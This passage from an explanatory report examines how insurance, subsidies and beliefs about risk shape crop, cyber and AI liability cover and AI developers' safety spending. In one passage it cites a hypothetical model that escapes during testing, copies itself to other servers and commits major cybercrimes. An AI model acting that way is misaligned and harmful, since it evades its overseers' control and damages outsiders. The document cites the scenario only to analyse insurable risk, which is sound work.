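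The insurance pays for those bad harvests. In *A Comparison of Subjective and Historical Yield Distributions*, Buzby, Kenkel and colleagues (1990) calculated the fair premium (the premium equal to expected claims) for the same group of farmers, once from the records and once from the farmers' beliefs. They interviewed 40 of the farmers again in 1989, after a severe drought. The table shows the fair premium for $1,000 of cover at the 65% level.

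| Crop and year | From farm records | From farmers' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1987 | $16.90 | $8.80 |
| Soybeans, 1987 | $21.80 | $11.10 |
| Corn, 1989 | $26.90 | $10.60 |
| Soybeans, 1989 | $39.30 | $12.80 |

In 1987, farmers valued the cover at about half of what their records implied. The gap was larger for rarer losses. Farmers valued corn cover at the 50% level, which pays only after a disastrous harvest, at 38% of what their records implied. The interviewers had even asked farmers for the lowest yield they could ever expect, to make them think about disasters they had not experienced.

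The 1988 drought widened the gap by raising the premium implied by the records much more than the premium implied by farmers' beliefs. Farmers hardly changed their estimates of their worst possible harvest. In flood insurance, by contrast, demand jumps after a disaster and then fades. Farmers may still buy more cover after a drought without becoming more pessimistic, because they have seen the insurer pay. *Recency effects and participation at the extensive and intensive margins* (Che, Feng and Hennessy, 2020) argues that recent weather and recent payments both probably influence how much land farmers insure and how much cover they choose.

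Farmers can also be too pessimistic. *The Accuracy of Producers' Probability Beliefs* (Sherrick, 2002) compared the rainfall expectations of 54 Illinois grain farmers with a century of readings from a nearby weather station. Heavy rain in April delays planting, and the farmers put the median at 4.5 inches on average when it was 3.6. Rain in July helps the crop, and they put the median at 3.0 inches when it was 3.4. Because both errors were pessimistic, these farmers would tend to overvalue insurance against bad weather.

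Farmers cannot control the rain, but they can influence how well a crop survives it. If they are pessimistic about the weather but optimistic about avoiding bad harvests, that would suggest control optimism. This interpretation is tentative because the rainfall and yield studies questioned different farmers in different states.

### Do these beliefs affect who buys?

*The effects of overconfident yield forecasting on cross-coverage level crop insurance demand* models farmers who are too sure of their yield forecasts. In the model, farmers choose less cover as their overconfidence grows, and eventually choose none.

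The evidence from real purchases is mixed. *Farmers' Subjective Yield Distributions* (Umarov and Sherrick, 2005) found that farmers were overconfident but could not establish a link between overconfidence and insurance use. *Producers' Yield and Yield Risk* (Egelkraut, Garcia and colleagues, 2006) did find a link among 258 Illinois corn farmers. Overconfidence showed up mainly as a belief in above-average yields, and underconfidence as a belief in above-average variability. *Three Essays on Crop Insurance* (Umarov, 2009) found no relationship between farmers' expected yields and their purchases, and suggested that farmers' belief that they were better than average might come from how researchers asked about it.

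Subsidies could hide the effect of beliefs in these studies. By 2001, the government was paying 59% of the premium at the 65% coverage level. A farmer who put the risk at half the insurer's estimate would still expect to gain from buying, so optimists and pessimists would often make the same choice.

Some farmers may also choose insurance for reasons that have little to do with probabilities. In *Securing Break-Even*, Gong, Feng and colleagues propose that farmers are aiming for a target income, especially one that covers their costs. Suppose a farmer expects to earn $750 an acre and has costs of $600. A 75% guarantee would still leave a loss of about $38 an acre in a bad year, while an 80% guarantee would cover the costs exactly. This farmer might reject the cheaper 75% policy even while agreeing with the insurer about the risk.

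### Subsidy, information and fear of risk

Just, Calvin and Quiggin (1994), in *Adverse Selection in Crop Insurance*, studied why farmers buy insurance by dividing the benefit of a policy into three parts. The first is the subsidy, calculated from the insurer's estimate of the risk. The second is the change in the expected gain when the farmer's beliefs about the risk replace the insurer's estimate. The rest of the benefit is the value of a steadier income.

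Suppose the insurer expects to pay claims of $20 an acre and charges the farmer $14 after a 30% subsidy. By the insurer's estimate, the farmer gains $6. A farmer who expects claims of only $12, $8 less than the insurer does, expects to lose $2. If the steadier income is worth $1 to that farmer, the policy still looks like a $1 loss, and the farmer refuses it.

The study combined a national farm survey from 1988 with a telephone survey in which farmers estimated their average yield and their chances of harvesting at least 50%, 65% and 75% of it. Corn farmers who had bought insurance could expect to gain an average of $1.92 an acre from it, not counting the value of lower risk. Those who had not bought it would have lost $0.65 an acre at the 65% level of cover. At the 75% level, where the percentage subsidy was smaller, they would have lost $3.69 an acre.

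Differences in belief between farmers and the insurer made insurance less attractive to almost all farmers, including most of those who bought it. Buyers and non-buyers both expected to harvest 18 to 20 bushels an acre more corn than the average used to set their guarantee, largely because that average was out of date. Without the subsidy, neither group would have expected to gain from insurance. In the final version of their paper, Just, Calvin and Quiggin (1999) concluded that farmers bought insurance mainly for the subsidy or because the insurer had underestimated their risk, and that aversion to risk mattered little.

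This looks like adverse selection, since the buyers expected larger claims relative to their premiums. But the calculation uses farmers' beliefs, so it can't distinguish safe farmers from optimistic ones. Suppose two Kentucky farmers both think $8.80 is a fair premium, and one is right but the other's fair premium is actually $16.90. Both would refuse to pay $16.90, and both would count in the study as having information the insurer lacked. Just and colleagues recognised this and called for yield histories to compare with farmers' beliefs. The Kentucky records suggest that some of the apparent information was optimism.

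The sample is also small. Only 48 of the corn farmers had usable insurance data, compared with 346 without insurance, and the researchers had to drop many insured farmers because they could not find their policies.

### What it cost to get farmers to buy

Congress began paying 30% of the premium for the two lower levels of coverage in 1980, but by 1988 farmers had insured only about a quarter of eligible land. A 1994 law raised the subsidies and made a basic policy almost free. A 2000 law raised the subsidy from about 42% to 59% of the premium for 65% coverage, and from about 24% to 55% for 75% coverage. Insured land grew from 100 million acres in 1994 to 265 million in 2009. The subsidies were one cause of this growth. Farmers also briefly had to insure to receive other farm payments, and insurers introduced new kinds of policy.

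Farmers consider the subsidy closely when choosing crop insurance. Babcock and Hart (2005), in *Influence of the Premium Subsidy on Farmers' Crop Insurance Coverage Decisions*, found that few bought more cover than the amount that earned the largest subsidy. *Economics of Crop Insurance Participation and Producer Heterogeneity* likewise concludes that, apart from attitudes to risk, what farmers pay for each option affects their choice most.

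The Kentucky figures give a rough idea of why a 30% subsidy was too little. For insurance to be worth buying, a farmer who did not mind risk would have needed a subsidy of 48% for corn and 49% for soybeans in 1987, and 61% for corn and 67% for soybeans in 1989, after the drought. The later rate of 59% would have been enough in 1987 and nearly enough for corn in 1989. A farmer willing to pay 1.5 times their expected claims would have needed only 22% to 24% in 1987, but the national study found little sign of such caution. Some farmers probably also went without insurance because they expected Congress to pay disaster aid, as it often did.

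A subsidy is an expensive way to get optimistic farmers to buy insurance, because it also goes to farmers who would have bought it anyway. Suppose 25 of 100 farmers would pay a full premium of $2,000, and a 60% subsidy raises the number of buyers to 80. The government then spends $96,000 a year to gain 55 buyers, which is about $1,745 for each, or 87% of the full premium.

The AI developer will pay $7.5 million for cover priced at $26 million, so a subsidy like the one for crop insurance would require the government to contribute $18.5 million a year, or 71% of the premium. If the insurer's estimate of 2% is right, the expected claims are $20 million and the public pays for most of them. If the developer's estimate of 0.5% is right, the expected claims are only $5 million, and the public pays nearly four times that amount to get the developer to buy cover.

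Percentage subsidies also give the most money to the riskiest farms. With a 60% subsidy, a field with a fair premium of $10 an acre receives $6, and one with a fair premium of $50 receives $30. This gives farmers a reason to plant the riskier field, or a riskier crop, even if it would otherwise earn up to $24 an acre less. Just and colleagues thought the effect of insurance on how much farmers grow was difficult to assess.

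Payments vary widely by place. According to farmdoc daily (2026), farmers in Gaines County, Texas, received $795 million more in claims than they paid in premiums between 2014 and 2024. Farmers in McLean County, Illinois, paid nearly $63 million more than they received, even with the subsidy. The Illinois farmers may have been overcharged or may have been lucky, since the period begins just after the 2012 drought. When the House of Representatives proposed changes to supplemental cover in 2025, an article in farmdoc daily called the plan "income support for high-risk farmland". Congress raised most of the basic subsidy rates by three to five percentage points that year.

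The government can instead tie support to what farmers do. An article in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, describes a federal discount introduced in 2021. It gave insured farmers $5 off per acre if they planted cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests. Nearly 2,000 farmers joined a similar programme in Iowa. Such a discount can change what farmers do without changing their beliefs, because they only need to think that $5 covers enough of the cost.

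### How AI developers differ from farmers

Crop insurers can compare a farm with thousands of others that had the same weather. If one farm's harvest fails while its neighbours' do not, management or soil is the likely cause. There are only a few leading AI developers, and their models and customers differ, so an insurer has much less to compare. Businesses that use AI are more like farmers, because there are many of them.

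Farmers also have much better records than AI developers. The Kentucky farmers had 17 years of harvests from their own land, but the value of insurance based on their expectations still differed by a factor of two from the value based on their records. Developers have no comparable record against which to check their estimates of a $1 billion loss, so there is little reason to expect those estimates to be more accurate.

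A farmer who wrongly expects no drought mostly loses their own income. But when an AI developer causes more harm than it can pay for, its victims bear the rest. The public therefore has a stronger reason to want AI developers insured than to want farmers insured. A percentage subsidy would be a risky way to get developers insured, because the most money would go to those whose models were most likely to hurt someone.

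## How insurance changes spending on safety

A developer with no insurance pays for the harm its models cause, so its own beliefs decide how much it spends on preventing that harm. Franzoni works out the amount under strict liability, where the developer pays damages *d* however careful it was. If care *x* costs *c*(*x*) and the developer puts the probability of harm at *p*₁(*x*), its total expected cost is *c*(*x*) + *p*₁(*x*) × *d*. This is lowest where

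*c*′(*x*) = −*p*₁′(*x*) × *d*.

The left side is the cost of a little more care, and the right side is how much the developer believes that care would reduce expected damages. The developer keeps spending until another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar.

Suppose damages would be $1 billion and the developer can buy testing a million dollars at a time.

| Spending on testing | Developer's estimate of the risk | Saving from the last $1 million |
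|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | |
| $1 million | 0.60% | $4.0 million |
| $2 million | 0.40% | $2.0 million |
| $3 million | 0.28% | $1.2 million |
| $4 million | 0.22% | $0.6 million |

The developer stops spending at $3 million because the fourth million would save only $600,000. If damages were $2 billion, the fourth million would save $1.2 million and the developer would spend it too.

If the developer thought every risk in the table was one percentage point higher, it would still spend $3 million, because the savings would be the same. Baseline optimism therefore doesn't reduce care by itself, but doubting that precautions work does. Baseline optimism matters more when the developer decides whether to release a model. A developer that expects a model to earn $15 million and cause $5 million of damages would release it, but would not if it accepted an insurer's estimate of $20 million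 in damages.

### Whose estimate sets the level of care

When the premium depends on the developer's precautions, the insurer's beliefs also affect how much the developer spends on safety. Suppose a safety measure costs $6 million a year. The insurer thinks it would cut the chance of the $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%, while the developer thinks it would cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.3%. Without insurance, the developer expects the measure to save $2 million. Even with its 50% markup for risk, it values the measure at only $3 million, so it doesn't adopt it.

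With full cover, the developer would save on its premium instead. An insurer with a 30% loading charges $26 million without the measure and $13 million with it. The $13 million discount is more than the measure costs, so the developer would adopt it without changing its mind about how well it works.

But this developer won't buy insurance, because cover and the measure together cost $19 million a year and it will pay at most $7.5 million to be rid of the risk. Without insurance, it doesn't adopt the measure. If the insurer is right, a $6 million measure that would have prevented $10 million of expected harm goes unused.

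Insurance has more effect on a developer that is only mildly optimistic. A developer that thinks the measure would cut the chance of the loss from 1.5% to 1.3% also wouldn't pay for it if uninsured. But it would pay up to $22.5 million to be rid of the risk, and cover and the measure together cost $19 million, so it buys both. A developer has to put the chance of the loss at about 1.73% or more before it will buy cover without the measure, but only at about 1.27% to buy cover with it. The discount therefore leads some developers to buy cover who otherwise wouldn't, but not the most optimistic ones, whose precautions are furthest from what the insurer would recommend.

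Insurance can also reduce care. Suppose a developer thinks the measure would cut the chance of the loss from 3% to 2%. If uninsured, it would pay for the measure because it would expect to save $10 million. But an insurer that thinks the measure would cut the chance only from 2% to 1.8% offers a discount of $2.6 million. The developer buys full cover for $26 million and drops the measure.

| Developer's belief about the measure | Insurer's belief | Uses the measure if uninsured | Buys cover | Uses the measure when cover is on offer |
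|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 0.3% | 2% to 1% | No | No | No |
| 1.5% to 1.3% | 2% to 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3% to 2% | 2% to 1.8% | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last case, the insurer can see whether the developer uses the measure, and it prices the measure honestly. If the insurer is right, dropping the measure saves $6 million a year and adds only $2 million of expected harm. If the developer is right, dropping it adds $10 million of expected harm. The developer may well be the better judge, since it knows its own safeguards. It might also keep the measure because a disaster would drive away customers and damage its reputation, and liability insurance doesn't cover those losses. In this example, it would keep the measure if it valued those losses at more than about $340 million.

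### Moral hazard

Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss, once made people doubt that liability insurance should exist. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) cites a scholar who wrote that people at the start of the nineteenth century would have considered such insurance immoral. The Soviet Union banned it completely.

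Shavell imagines a precaution that costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. If the insurer can see the precaution, it lowers the premium for full cover by $3,000, and the customer takes the precaution. If the insurer can't see it, a fully insured customer has no reason to take it, so full cover costs $10,000.

The customer may then prefer a smaller policy. With $60,000 of cover, the customer would pay the other $40,000 of any loss, so the precaution would save the customer an average of $1,200 (3% of $40,000), which is more than the precaution costs. The insurer can predict that the customer will take the precaution, so it charges only $4,200, or 7% of $60,000. Shavell calculates that a moderately risk-averse customer with $150,000 would choose this policy over full cover.

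However, retention encourages a precaution only to the extent that the customer believes it works. If Shavell's customer thought the precaution cut the chance of a loss only from 10% to 9%, they would have to bear the whole $100,000 before it was worth $1,000 to them. The developer that thinks the safety measure cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.3% would have to bear $3 billion before it paid $6 million for the measure (ignoring its risk markup). The loss is only $1 billion, so no deductible is large enough. The developer that thinks the measure cuts the chance from 3% to 2% would have to bear $600 million. A large deductible can preserve precautions the developer believes in, but to get ones the developer doubts, the insurer has to offer a discount or make them a condition of cover.

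An insurer that can't inspect its customers in advance can investigate after a loss and refuse to pay if the customer skipped a required precaution. Shavell shows that this can work as well as a discount. But if the developer can't pay the damages itself, the insurer's refusal leaves victims without full compensation.

Shavell concludes that moral hazard alone is no reason to ban liability insurance. Victims receive full compensation whether or not the injurer has a policy, and the injurer pays for its own carelessness through a higher premium or less coverage. Shavell assumes that injurers can always pay and that victims always sue.

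### When insurance could reduce harm

Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall despite moral hazard. If a company already took the right amount of care without insurance, an insurer would have nothing to improve. Trout therefore first looks for *distortions*, meaning reasons companies take too little or too much care, and then considers whether insurers can correct them.

| Distortion | Effect on an uninsured company | How an insurer might correct it |
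|---|---|---|
| Too few assets | It ignores harm that it could not pay for | Charge for all the harm the policy covers |
| Research that rivals can copy | It pays the whole cost and gets part of the benefit | Fund research for all its customers |
| A race for market share | It spends on speed instead of safety | Refuse cover below a minimum standard |
| A shared reputation | It ignores the damage its accident would do to rivals | Enforce the same safety rules on all of them |
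| Overconfidence | It underestimates rare disasters | Charge according to the insurer's estimate |
| Managers who soon move on | They neglect losses that may come after they leave | Turn a distant loss into a yearly cost |

Suppose some safety research costs $6 million and would save each of five developers $2 million in expected damages. No developer will pay for it alone, but an insurer that covers all five would save $10 million in claims. A race for market share is harder for an insurer to correct. Trout concedes that fair premiums alone would not help, because each company would still face the same trade-off between speed and safety. The insurer would also have to, for example, fund research or enforce a safety code.

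Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that fears bankruptcy from lawsuits may take too much care, while one that fears bankruptcy from poor sales takes too little. A start-up that will run out of money next year unless its new AI model succeeds has little reason to guard against a lawsuit five years away. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help such a company. Trout replies that insurers have tools besides premiums, including refusing cover.

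Trout expects insurers to achieve less where an accident harms the company's own customers, because customers avoid products they know to be unsafe. Insurers could achieve more where a rare disaster harms outsiders. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. For the largest developers, Trout thinks the race for market share and overconfidence matter more than a lack of assets.

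Whether insurers succeed depends on the types of risk, customer and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. If many insurers compete, each may hesitate to pay for research that also helps its rivals. If losses are rare, an underwriter can win business with low prices and leave the claims to a successor. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for AI catastrophes, ideally a mutual that developers own, and thinks governments would have to require developers to join.

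Insurance corrects a developer's overconfidence only if the insurer's estimate is more accurate than the developer's. A mutual is owned by the developers it insures, so its estimate may not differ from theirs. If every member believed that the $6 million measure cut the chance of a loss from 0.5% to 0.3%, a mutual with the same 30% loading would offer a discount of $2.6 million, and no member would adopt the measure. The mutual could still fund shared research, because its members would only have to agree that the research is useful.

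### Do insurers prevent losses or only limit moral hazard?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. Insurers collect detailed information about risk and lose money if they misjudge it, while an official who sets a poor rule doesn't pay for the resulting accidents. An insurer can also offer a choice of precautions with a price for each, so customers who can reduce risk cheaply take more of them.

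A shorter version for the Cato Institute gives many examples. Product liability insurers review designs and warning labels, and pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills. Insurers in Florida offer discounts for metal clips that hold a roof on in a hurricane. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Car insurers also pay for an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings.

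The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 critique Trout discusses, think that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance creates, which is that insured people have less reason to prevent losses. Suppose roof clips cost $200 a year and prevent $300 of expected damage. An uninsured owner who knows this would buy them. A fully insured owner has no reason to buy them unless the insurer offers a $300 discount. The discount makes the house only as safe as it would have been without insurance.

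Insurance can increase spending on safety when the owner underestimates the danger, as many owners in the flood surveys did. An uninsured owner who expects the roof clips to prevent only $100 of damage doesn't buy them, but an insured owner with the same belief does. Disagreement about risk is therefore one reason insurance can reduce harm, provided the owner buys a policy.

Lojack is a stronger example for Ben-Shahar and Logue because it doesn't depend on anyone's mistake. Thieves can't tell which cars have a transmitter, so each transmitter also protects other people's cars. No single owner has reason to pay for that protection, but an insurer that covers many cars does. Crash ratings also help drivers in general. Trout thinks car insurers cooperated on them because a few large companies cover most of the market, and considers such cooperation rare.

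Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees for injuries at work, provides more systematic evidence. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's injury record, especially at larger firms. This may show only that tailored premiums work better than flat ones, which Abraham and Schwarcz could accept. A better test would compare insured companies with uninsured ones. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that requiring insurance can improve outcomes. But the requirement there addressed the risk that companies would go bankrupt and leave others to pay, which is less relevant to the largest AI developers.

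Critics also have examples of insurers making safety worse. According to Trout, they point to insurers that encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. *The Dark Side of Insurance* describes car insurers lobbying against self-driving cars, which could cut fatal accidents by 90% but shrink the car insurance market by 60%.

A safer industry can leave an insurer with less income. In the example of the $6 million measure, the loading falls from $6 million on the $26 million policy to $3 million on the $13 million one. The insurer gains from a safety improvement made during the year, because it has already collected the premium, but it may earn less once it renews the policy. Competition limits the temptation to ignore cheap precautions, since a rival could win the customer by offering a discount for them.

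Insurers also give discounts only for precautions that reduce claims. If courts made the developer pay for only a quarter of the harm, the discount for the safety measure would fall from $13 million to $3.25 million, and the insured developer would drop the measure. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly argued to a California working group on AI that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless they are liable for it. Legal advice that halved the developer's chance of having to pay would earn the same discount as safety work that halved the chance of harm.

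The dispute over whether insurance improves safety now extends to AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, base their doubts on cyber insurance, while Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, is more hopeful based on the same market. For now, many insurers are excluding AI losses, which CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion may discourage a business from using AI, but the business gets no discount for using AI more safely. A developer whose policy excludes AI losses must rely on its own estimate of what safety work is worth, as if it had no insurance.

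### What an insurer needs to see

To offer a discount for a safety measure, an insurer has to know whether the developer uses the measure and how much harm it prevents. An inspection can establish whether the measure is in use, but the harm it prevents is harder to estimate because past claims provide so little information about new models.

Trout and colleagues propose using tests in place of a claims record. An insurer would ask about a system's safeguards and how the company manages AI, then run or require performance tests and *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The scores would help set the premium. The insurer would repeat the tests while the policy was in force, and could require a technical investigation before settling a major claim.

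Tests can settle some disagreements but not others. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts, testers get a model to break its rules 20 times without the safety measure and ten times with it. Both parties can accept that the measure halves common failures. The insurer might infer that it also halves the chance of the $1 billion loss, from 2% to 1%. The developer might think such a loss would have a different cause, and still expect the measure to reduce the chance only from 0.5% to 0.3%.

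An insurer can observe more when it covers a business that uses AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes pricing each task based on a record of the agent's actions and what the customer could lose. Deleting a file may be harmless in a test environment but very expensive at a bank. In a simulation with 25,000 tasks, charging every user of the same product the same price produced an average pricing error of $17,700 per task, which the proposed method reduced to $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by at least $17,000 per task and undercharged some financial businesses by up to $55,000.

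The largest losses fell when the records used to set prices also triggered a human review or another control before a dangerous action. More accurate prices alone did not make the agents safer. In a test on 1,000 real records of coding agents, such controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The researchers estimated the losses from their own rules, so actual claims could differ considerably. The method also requires an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, so it would be much less useful for insuring the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers may use the model for almost anything.

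A shared standard can spare each insurer from designing its own inspection. It lists the safeguards a company should have, and an independent auditor checks whether the company has them. An auditor can also examine confidential test results that a developer might not want to give to several competing insurers. The precedent usually cited is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use audit reports to speed up their own assessments, and perhaps refuse to cover companies that do not meet certain standards.

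AIUC-1 is an attempt at such a standard for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers AI insurance. Its co-founders include Rune Kvist, formerly of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former insurance partner at McKinsey. They and Trout argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance can reward safe AI as early fire insurance rewarded safer buildings. Trout works for AIUC, and Kvist and Dattani contributed to the proposals by Trout and colleagues, so some of the strongest support for audits and standards comes from people who would profit from them. Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are among the start-ups that compete with AIUC to price or cover AI risk.

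A company can sell both the standard and the insurance without having a conflict of interest. The insurers who founded Underwriters Laboratories had to pay for fires, so a lax test would have cost them money. A company that pays AI claims has the same reason to be strict. But a company that earns fees for audits and policies while another insurer pays the claims may gain more by passing as many customers as possible. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout acknowledges that outside verification could turn into "box-ticking exercises".

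Insurers could find out whether a safety standard reduces losses by comparing the claims of certified customers with those of similar uncertified customers. For a chatbot that makes small, costly errors every week, a year of claims might be enough. For a $1 billion loss, the comparison could take decades, and a developer that doubts the standard would have little reason to change its mind in the meantime.

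## Cyber insurance and whether it made firms safer

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from cyberattacks and computer system failures, is the closest precedent for AI liability insurance. Insurers began selling it with little data on past claims, the technology kept changing, and many customers depended on the same few software suppliers.

The cyber insurance market grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in the US to require companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. People who learned of a breach could sue, and companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to make the market grow faster. Officials hoped insurers would charge lower premiums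 to companies with good computer security, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers.

### What managers believed about cyberattacks

*Perceptions of Corporate Cyber Risks and Insurance Decision-Making* (de Smidt and Botzen, 2018), a Dutch survey, suggests that companies without cyber cover think attacks at least as likely as insurers do. Its 172 respondents, surveyed in 2016, helped decide how their organisations handled cyber risk, and most worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Two thirds expected a successful attack on their own organisation about once in ten years, and about two thirds thought an attack would cost less than €1 million. Only 18% had cyber insurance, and another 23% planned to buy it.

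Cover cost between 0.5% and 3% of the policy limit, or €5,000 to €30,000 a year for €1 million. A manager who saw a 4% chance of losing €1 million each year would expect to lose €40,000 a year, more than even the most expensive policy cost. Insurance might not pay for lost customers or a damaged reputation, which most respondents expected after an attack. But even if it paid for only half of the loss, cover would be worth €20,000 a year, more than most policies cost.

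Optimism about the probability therefore doesn't explain why so few bought insurance. Confidence in their own organisation may partly explain it, since 91% trusted it at least to some extent to prevent an attack or deal with one. Many had also never put a number on the risk. When asked for a best estimate, 65 of the 172 gave no probability and 115 gave no cost. And 90% said someone else was ultimately responsible for cyber risk.

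De Smidt and Botzen conclude that managers overestimate the probability of an attack and underestimate its cost. The second conclusion is doubtful. They note that most estimates were far below the $4 million average in a global study of data breaches, but the managers' average estimate was €4.6 million. A few very large losses can also raise an average so much that most companies are right to expect less.

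Managers' beliefs about cyber risk seem to affect which companies buy insurance. Thlon and Strupczewski (2023) surveyed large Polish companies and found that managers' views of the likelihood and severity of an attack significantly affected their insurance decisions.

It is harder to establish whether managers are overconfident. In a worldwide survey that de Smidt and Botzen cite, 39% of respondents were very confident that their organisation could cope with cyberattacks and 54% had no process for responding to one, but these two groups may not overlap. Confidence is lower for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 survey in which only 20% of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models. In another survey, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. Because the two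 surveys were separate, they cannot show whether the confident companies had fewer breaches.

### How insurers set their early prices

Insurers had little idea of the risk either. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings that insurers made with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. Insurers explained their prices in 56 of them. Some used surveys and academic reports, some relied on their underwriters' experience, and several copied their competitors. One had received no claims in three years. Another used ten years of claims against people who manage employee benefit plans to estimate how cyber losses would grow.

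Copying another insurer's prices is cheap, and a regulator may accept it, but it makes the market's estimate of the risk less reliable than it looks. Ten insurers with similar prices may have made only one or two independent estimates, and if those are too low, all ten will lose money together.

The filings included 69 different price schedules. Nineteen set a flat rate that took little or no account of the customer. In one of these, the insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.2% and the average loss at $49,800, so it expected about $100 in claims per customer and charged each one $153. The other 50 based the price on the customer's size and adjusted it for factors such as industry, and 39 of those also adjusted it for the customer's answers to security questions.

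For companies with up to $100 million in assets, one insurer charged $5,000 for $1 million of cover and about $14,900 for $5 million. Another insurer asked whether the customer had a written security policy and whether it reviewed the policy every year. It cut the premium by 10% to 20% if both answers were yes and raised it by 10% to 20% if both were no. On a $14,900 premium, the answers could make a difference of almost $6,000. This gave companies a good reason to write a security policy but little reason to follow it. Most questionnaires covered whether such policies existed but not what they contained, and only one included a question about how much the company spent on security.

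Security still somewhat affected price, because insurers multiplied several of these adjustments together. If three of them each ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, the company with the worst answers would pay about 3.4 times as much as the one with the best. What insurers measured was a bigger weakness than how much weight they gave it.

### Ransomware and the price cycle

For some years insurers' guesses about cyber risk were good enough. In 2017 US insurers paid out only about 32% of their cyber premiums in claims, even though the major attacks WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world that year. This share is called the *loss ratio*, and insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%.

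Then ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, became much more common. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a huge rise in claims in 2019 and 2020 that insurers had not anticipated. The loss ratio rose to about two thirds, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023), US premiums more than doubled between 2019 and 2021 to $4.6 billion, excluding policies from the less regulated surplus market. Insurers also began to require particular safeguards.

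The pandemic explains part of the surge, because companies sent their employees home to work on poorly protected computers. But claims were already rising in 2019, so insurers had probably also underestimated ransomware. Part of the increase in premiums may have been a larger charge for uncertainty, so an insurer that tripled a premium did not necessarily think attacks were three times as likely.

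High prices attracted competitors. PropertyCasualty360's *The state of the cyber insurance market in 2025* (2025) describes many new insurers and mostly flat or falling prices. In September 2026, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported that US prices were still declining although loss ratios were rising. *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that prices had levelled off by December, after falling for 13 consecutive quarters. The rating agency S&P expects that US prices could rise in the second half of 2027, while European insurers remain under pressure.

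The long decline in cyber insurance prices is poor evidence that companies became safer. In *The Cyber Insurance Market Needs Rate*, the insurer At-Bay counted 19% more ransomware incidents among its claims in 2024 than the year before, and each cost 13% more on average, which raises the total cost by about 34%. At-Bay wants higher prices, and some of the increase may come from having more customers, but its figures are not evidence that the danger was receding. Other kinds of business insurance were also getting cheaper. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports that commercial insurance prices worldwide had fallen for nine quarters in a row. Cyber prices started to fall about a year earlier, probably because they had risen so steeply.

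Uptake has grown more slowly than the industry hoped. Romanosky and colleagues reported that about a third of US companies had some cyber cover. Close to half did in healthcare, technology and retail, where companies hold a lot of personal data, but barely 5% did in manufacturing. They also cited a forecast that US premiums would reach $20 billion by 2025. CyberCube's *Projecting Cyber Insurance Growth* puts premiums for separate cyber policies at only about $8 billion in 2023. Hughes (2026) reports in *Cyber insurance growth challenged as rates fall and AI evolves* that the reinsurer Swiss Re still expects demand to grow as companies become more dependent on computers.

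### How bad could a cyber catastrophe be?

An attack on Windows or a large cloud provider could harm thousands of insured companies at once. Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate such losses, and the estimates differ widely. CyberCube, which sells one of these models, estimated that US insurers needed about $20 billion of capital in 2023 to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 250 years. The cyber insurer Coalition put insured US losses in such a year at $30 billion. If capital costs 10% a year, holding the extra $10 billion would add $1 billion to the industry's yearly costs, an eighth of CyberCube's estimate of premiums.

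The two figures may not cover the same policies, which could explain part of the gap. They are closer together than some hurricane estimates, but hurricane modellers can check their estimates against a long record of storms. No cyber incident has cost insurers close to either figure. NotPetya cost them about $3 billion, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

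Estimates of the damage to the whole economy are far higher. A 2023 scenario from Lloyd's put US losses from a major attack at $1.1 trillion over five years. Insurers would pay for only a small part of this, because most policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

### Arguments over what the policies covered

NotPetya also showed that insurers could owe money for cyberattacks under policies they had priced for other risks. The drug company Merck put its losses from the attack at $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Western governments had blamed the Russian military, so several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The courts reasoned that the exclusion applied to traditional warfare and that insurers could have changed the wording if they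 wanted it to apply to cyberattacks. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

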